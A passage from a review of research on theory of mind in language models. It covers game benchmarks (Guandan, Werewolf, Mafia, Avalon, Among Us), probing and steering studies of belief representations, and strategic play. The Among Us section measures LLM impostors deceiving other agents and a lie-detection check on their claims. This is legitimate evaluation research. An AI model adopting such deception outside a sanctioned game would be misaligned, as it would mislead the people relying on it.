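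This doesn't follow for most rounds. Alice has to name a single code, and if Eve picks the correct one half the time, that code is usually the best prediction. The first round is better evidence, because Eve has no earlier hints and can only choose at random among 24 codes, but the models still predicted that she would succeed. Only Llama pointed out that she would be guessing.

### Higher scores in a card game

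An older study shows how easily a better score can be mistaken for better reasoning about others. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested models on a Chinese card game in which two pairs of partners, who may not talk, race to get rid of their cards. If both members of a pair finish before their opponents, the pair earns 4 points and the other pair loses 4.

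With the basic prompt, the model plans its moves and evaluates them. The first-order prompt adds a step in which it infers the other players' cards and strategies, and the second-order prompt also asks what opponents believe about its own intentions. These are GPT-4 Turbo's average scores over 40 games against each opponent:

| Prompt | Random player | Rule-based program | DanZero+ |
|---|---|---|---|
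| Basic | +3.78 | +2.98 | −2.97 |
| First-order | +4.00 | +3.32 | −3.14 |
| Second-order | +4.00 | +3.40 | −0.88 |

About three-quarters of GPT-4's overall gain from the second-order prompt came from games against DanZero+, a program trained on Guandan by reinforcement learning. Yim and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence of theory of mind, but they didn't check whether the model had inferred the right cards.

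Control experiments by Yim and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's scores in the card game Guandan depend on more than theory of mind. The two theory-of-mind prompts raised its average score by only 0.3 points. Playing in Chinese instead of English raised it by 2.7, which they attribute to the larger amount of Chinese text about Guandan in the training data. Using a trained program to narrow the choice to the five best moves added 2.8. Against DanZero+, GPT-3.5 lost 2.5 points per game from one pair of seats and 4 from the other. Swapping seats and languages can therefore show how much of a score comes from luck or familiarity with the game.

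### Better results without better use of beliefs

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs as well as wins. In their nine-player version of Werewolf, a separate program estimated each player's likely role from the events of the game. When the agents received these estimates, the village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 pairs of games, with both games in a pair started from the same random seed.

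Gao and colleagues leave open why the estimates helped the village, because two results do not fit well with the idea that better beliefs led villagers to better decisions. Agents took the action that the estimates suggested only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the village more than giving them only to the village. The prompt may be partly responsible, since agents without the estimates got the same belief-oriented prompt with the content removed, which could have confused them.

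An agent can also win a vote by speaking persuasively, without identifying a werewolf. To rule this out, researchers can have models judge finished games instead of playing. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) did this with Avalon, in which hidden traitors try to make a team's missions fail. Rewarding Qwen2.5 7B for identifying each player's side raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In a standard five-player game with two traitors, labeling every player loyal would be 60% accurate. Training on the results of full Avalon games was unstable, so playing didn't improve as much as identifying players' sides did.

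### Private questions during play

In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) asked agents about their beliefs during games of Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, without interrupting play. After every public message, their program copies each living agent's conversation and questions the copy. The original agent never sees the questions or the answers. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without, so there is no sign that questioning changed the outcome, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

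In 30 games between DeepSeek agents, the agents cast 86% of their votes for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious, compared with 24% expected by chance. The corresponding figure was 21% in Gao's Werewolf games, where an outside program supplied the beliefs. Agents apparently act on suspicions they state themselves much more readily than on estimates they are given.

Those suspicions were often wrong. When agents were at least 80% confident, their confidence averaged 90%, but they were right only 61% of the time. They also expected others to suspect them 2.6 times as often as the others reported doing so. That ratio may be exaggerated, because Karpov and colleagues counted a suspicion only if the other agent labelled the player as Mafia with at least 50% confidence. In the first round, 92% of the labels were "Unknown".

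Any single answer is also unreliable. When Karpov and colleagues repeated the same question at the same point in a game, 47% of answer pairs disagreed. Averages over many games are more trustworthy than an account of one agent's belief at one moment.

### Do impostors win by deceiving anyone?

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the most sustained case for measuring beliefs directly. It covers 21 models and 8,718 games of Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss and vote. An impostor can win by hiding until time runs out, without deceiving anyone in conversation.

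Each agent therefore states how likely every other player is to be an impostor, once before the discussion and once after it. An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion:

Δ*S* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*b*ⱼ,before − *b*ⱼ,after)

If three crewmates' suspicion goes from 20%, 40% and 30% to 50%, 40% and 60%, the score is −0.2. When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005. Yet impostors won about 26% of these games.

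The rules had a large effect on who won. With four crewmates, one impostor won 6.5% of games, while two impostors won 54%. Mirakhor then paired different models and had each pair swap sides. In 26 of 37 pairs, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them, so a model's win rate depends heavily on how often it plays each role.

In these mixed games, models that won more as crewmates were better at identifying impostors (a correlation of 0.81), but impostors' success was barely related to their deception scores (0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The first correlation depends on the rating method, and falls to 0.44 and 0.48 with two other standard methods.

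Mirakhor's conclusions that detection is solved and that impostors win without deceiving anyone are both uncertain. The detection score is one minus the mean squared error of an agent's probabilities that each other player is an impostor. If a share *p* of the other players are impostors, an agent that gives everyone the probability *p* scores 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). With Mirakhor's figures for *p*, this is about 0.82 in the smallest game with one impostor and 0.77 in the smallest game with two. The models averaged 0.87 and 0.75, so with two impostors they did slightly worse than an agent that suspected everyone equally.

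The claim that the stated probabilities are accurate has a similar problem. In the mixed games, the probabilities were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. But only 2% to 6% of the players being judged were impostors, far fewer than the rules of the game imply, so an agent that always answered 0% would have been off by only 2 to 6 points.

A negative deception score shows only that suspicion rose during the meeting. It might have risen more if the impostor had kept quiet. The program also makes lying harder, because it checks claims about locations against its records and can add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. But it gives impostors ready-made lies to choose from, so the score doesn't measure how well they invent their own. Replaying the same meetings with the impostor silent, and without the lie detector, would show how much the impostor's words change what the crewmates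 believe.

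## Do the models represent other agents' beliefs internally?

Votes, hints and points are all behaviour, and so are an agent's answers to questions about its suspicions. Psychologists studying chimpanzees found a limit to this kind of evidence long before anyone tested a language model.

### The behaviour-rule objection

Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee takes a banana only if the dominant chimpanzee hasn't seen it. It may understand that the dominant one doesn't know about the banana, or it may follow a rule such as "stay away from food that a dominant animal has faced".

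Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that chimpanzees probably do form abstract ideas about behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair can recognise a "threat display", expect a charge and get out of the way. The open question is whether it also attributes a mental state. If it does, it has to infer a belief from the situation and then predict behaviour from that belief:

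belief = *f*(situation), behaviour = *g*(belief)

But then a single rule, *h*(situation) = *g*(*f*(situation)), makes the same predictions without mentioning a belief. Povinelli and Vonk conclude that mental states explain nothing more here, and that more experiments of the same kind won't help. Penn and Povinelli defended a similar view in 2007.

One good reply to the sceptic is that beliefs make the explanation simpler. If there are four ways to learn where food is and five behaviours that depend on knowing it, direct rules need 4 × 5 = 20 links. An intermediate belief reduces this to 4 + 5 = 9, and a fifth way of learning adds one link instead of five. The sceptic can answer that the intermediate step doesn't have to be mental, since "has faced the food" would reduce the number of links just as much.

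Another reply relies on the animal's own experience. A chimpanzee could try on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same from outside except for their colour. If it has never watched anyone else wear them, it has no rule about how wearers behave. If it then treats a person in the opaque pair as unable to see, it has probably drawn on what the goggles did to its own sight. Even so, it might only have learned that it couldn't find things while wearing the opaque pair.

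The dispute is still open. Vonk (2020) writes that researchers have become more willing to credit animals with human-like abilities, though some remain sceptical. Povinelli has since written that his earlier optimism about settling such questions by experiment needs "considerable dampening".

The objection is even harder to answer for language models. Their training text contains many examples of people searching where they last saw something, as well as explicit statements of that rule. A goggles test is difficult too, because a model that only reads has no eyesight to draw on. But researchers can record and change everything that happens inside a model between the situation and the answer, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. They can therefore test whether the model represents the other agent's belief as a step in between.

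### Probes and interventions

A language model computes its hidden states in layers, with one list of numbers per layer for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers. A common kind is

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers, the probe learns *w* and *b*, and *σ* turns the result into a probability, such as the probability that a character believes a statement.

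A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes can extract a lot of information even from random features. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, which it can only memorise. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the meaningless ones, its selectivity (the gap between the two scores) is only 5 points. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that complex probes are more likely to pick up signals that the model does not use.

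In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal numbers while it is running and check whether its answer changes as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it tests whether those numbers affect the answer. A speedometer shows how fast a car is going, but pushing the needle back doesn't slow the car. Interventions can also mislead, for instance by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

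### One's own view and the character's

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The model then receives a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each attention head, a component that moves information from one word to another. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it. The first probe worked on many heads. The second did no better than chance on most heads, but its accuracy exceeded 80% on a group in the middle layers.

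They then steered the most informative heads while the model answered two-choice questions about characters' beliefs. The table shows accuracy when the character's belief is true, when it is false, and on pairs where the model had to answer both versions correctly. The last three columns are for DeepSeek-7B.

| Steering direction | Mistral: right | Mistral: wrong | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: right | DeepSeek: wrong | DeepSeek: both |
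|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| "The character believes it, but it's false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The third row shows why reading a belief with a probe isn't enough to establish that a model uses that belief. The row's direction comes from probes that could read the character's belief, yet steering along it had no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's stronger signal for what is true overrode the signal for what the character believes.

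The last row is the main result, but it is ambiguous. Steering along this direction may just push the model towards treating every story as a false-belief story, which would raise accuracy in one column and lower it in another. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, since its accuracy on pairs was no better than with random steering. Mistral's accuracy on pairs nearly doubled, so it must still have been distinguishing the two kinds of story.

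The result also bears on the argument from simplicity, because one internal direction modestly affects several kinds of answer. Steering Mistral along the direction found with belief questions raised its false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what the character would do, and from 22% to 38% on questions that infer a belief from an action. On the second kind of question, however, accuracy for true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

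### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how language models, mainly Llama 3 70B, compute what a character believes. In the test stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

The model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag marking whether it came first or second. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together with the tag "first drink". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model matches their tags, retrieves "first drink", and uses that tag to retrieve "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

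Their best evidence comes from an intervention on pairs of stories. In one pair, the first story's answer was "coffee", the second drink it mentioned, and the other story's answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. They copied the activity at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. From layer 56 onwards, this changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the word itself had been copied. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activity must have meant "first drink" rather than "tea". The pattern held across 80 pairs of stories.

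Some stories also state that one character can see the other's actions. When the model's internal activity for that sentence was copied from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

Prakash and colleagues describe this as a systematic solution to belief tracking, and it is clearly more than matching familiar stories. But the prompt includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the model may be following that rule. Each container is also filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but never has a false belief about it. And if Bob can't see Carla, asking what he believes is in the bottle is the same as asking what he put there. A general method for remembering who did what would be enough to answer these questions. However, Prakash and colleagues also found the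 mechanism in a separate set of stories that includes false beliefs.

### A slot and a switch

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, built on this work with stories that do contain false beliefs, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They studied models from three families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the mechanism separating belief from reality has two parts.

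The first is a slot that holds the colour. It works much the same way whether the text states Anna's belief or the model has to infer it from what she saw. In the untuned models, activity that controls one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. The two kinds of evidence lead to one internal state, as the argument from simplicity predicts. But the slot isn't specific to beliefs, because the same intervention changes answers about reality almost as strongly.

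The second part is a switch that acts when the model reaches the question. To test it, Steele and colleagues inserted activity from a sentence about someone's belief involving a different object and colour. The model then always answered questions about reality with the colour from Anna's belief, rather than the colour from the inserted sentence. Removing the switch from OLMo-2 cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

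A probe at the colour word could separate beliefs from facts with perfect accuracy, but the slot that controls the answer there doesn't distinguish them, so relying on the probe alone would have identified the wrong location.

Two other papers offer related evidence. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for discovering such mechanisms, reports separate sets of attention heads for two kinds of belief state. Adjusting these heads improved answers more reliably than adding a hint to the prompt, and it made fewer than 2% of previously correct answers wrong. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) report evidence that theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning work together inside language models rather than being isolated skills.

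These findings weaken the behaviour-rule objection that a model has a separate rule for every situation, but they don't refute the version in which the intermediate step is something like "the colour to give when the question is about Anna". Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as a belief, and their stories never require the model to predict what Anna will do.

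### Can a few parameters carry theory of mind?

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed the model itself instead of its activity. They estimated how sensitive performance on false-belief stories is to each parameter *θ*ⱼ:

*s*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (∂*ℓ*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ)²

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's error on story *i*. They selected the most sensitive parameters, left out those that also matter most for ordinary text, and overwrote the rest with an average value. This affected about 0.001% of the parameters, or some 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

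Average scores on theory-of-mind stories fell from 62% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 67% to 43% for Qwen2.5 7B. Of the 14 models that encode word positions in the most common way, 13 lost between 6 and 23 points. Jamba, which encodes them differently, improved slightly. Random changes did not cause similar drops.

The drops are somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 amounts of change per model and reported the most damaging one. More importantly, the changes weren't specific to theory of mind, since they also made models worse at copying text and at a general knowledge test. Qwen2.5 7B even lost 28 points on one set of stories in which the character knows the truth. The parameters help the model keep track of word order, and any reader who loses track of word order will fail a false-belief test. The experiment shows only that models' answers to belief questions depend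 on these parameters, although a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology quotes one of the researchers as saying that models use such parameter patterns to form internal "beliefs".

### From stories to live games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-option games, a poker variant and a game with a hidden impostor. Probes read the opponent's strategy, card or role from the model's internal state as it chose its move. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

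The models made poor use of this information, which is the same gap between knowing and acting, now measured inside the model. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the strategy the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's actual play. Steering a model towards a different view of its opponent moved its choices in the right direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a simple predictor given only the past moves identified the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the "belief" here may be little more than a count of those moves.

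Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters through 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They stopped its reasoning after every sentence and measured which type of opponent it judged most likely and which move it favoured. Its view of the opponent typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defects, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. Its choice of move settled at about 98% against every opponent. This order suggests the view shapes the move, but a model that had learned to write its decision last would show the same order. The model also strongly favoured the best move against a random opponent, which was to defect, even though it identified that opponent correctly only 26% of the time.

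Neither study tested whether the model represents what its opponent believes, which is different from estimating the opponent's card or strategy. No published study seems to have read a partner's beliefs from an agent's internal activity during live play and then changed that activity to see whether the agent acts differently. ToM2Vec comes close, but it trains the model to reproduce its partner's hidden states, so it shows that such a representation can be added, not that models already have one.

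The story findings may not carry over to agents in games. A model reading a story is told who saw what, whereas an agent in a game often has to work this out from a long history. The switch found by Steele and colleagues also acts at the question, and agents in games are usually prompted for a move with no mention of anyone's beliefs. If models look up a belief only when a question requires it, an agent may never look up its partner's beliefs. *Mind or Message?* (2026) audited agents in conversation and found their models of each other much weaker and more self-centred than the transcripts suggest.

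Rocca's word game would make a good test. Researchers could record a tailor's internal activity when the surgeon knows the tailor's profession, insert it into a game where the surgeon doesn't, and see whether the tailor's choice changes from "scalpel" to "stitches". Gemini 3.1 Pro would be the obvious model to try because it was the only one that reliably played this version correctly, but only Google has access to its internal activity.
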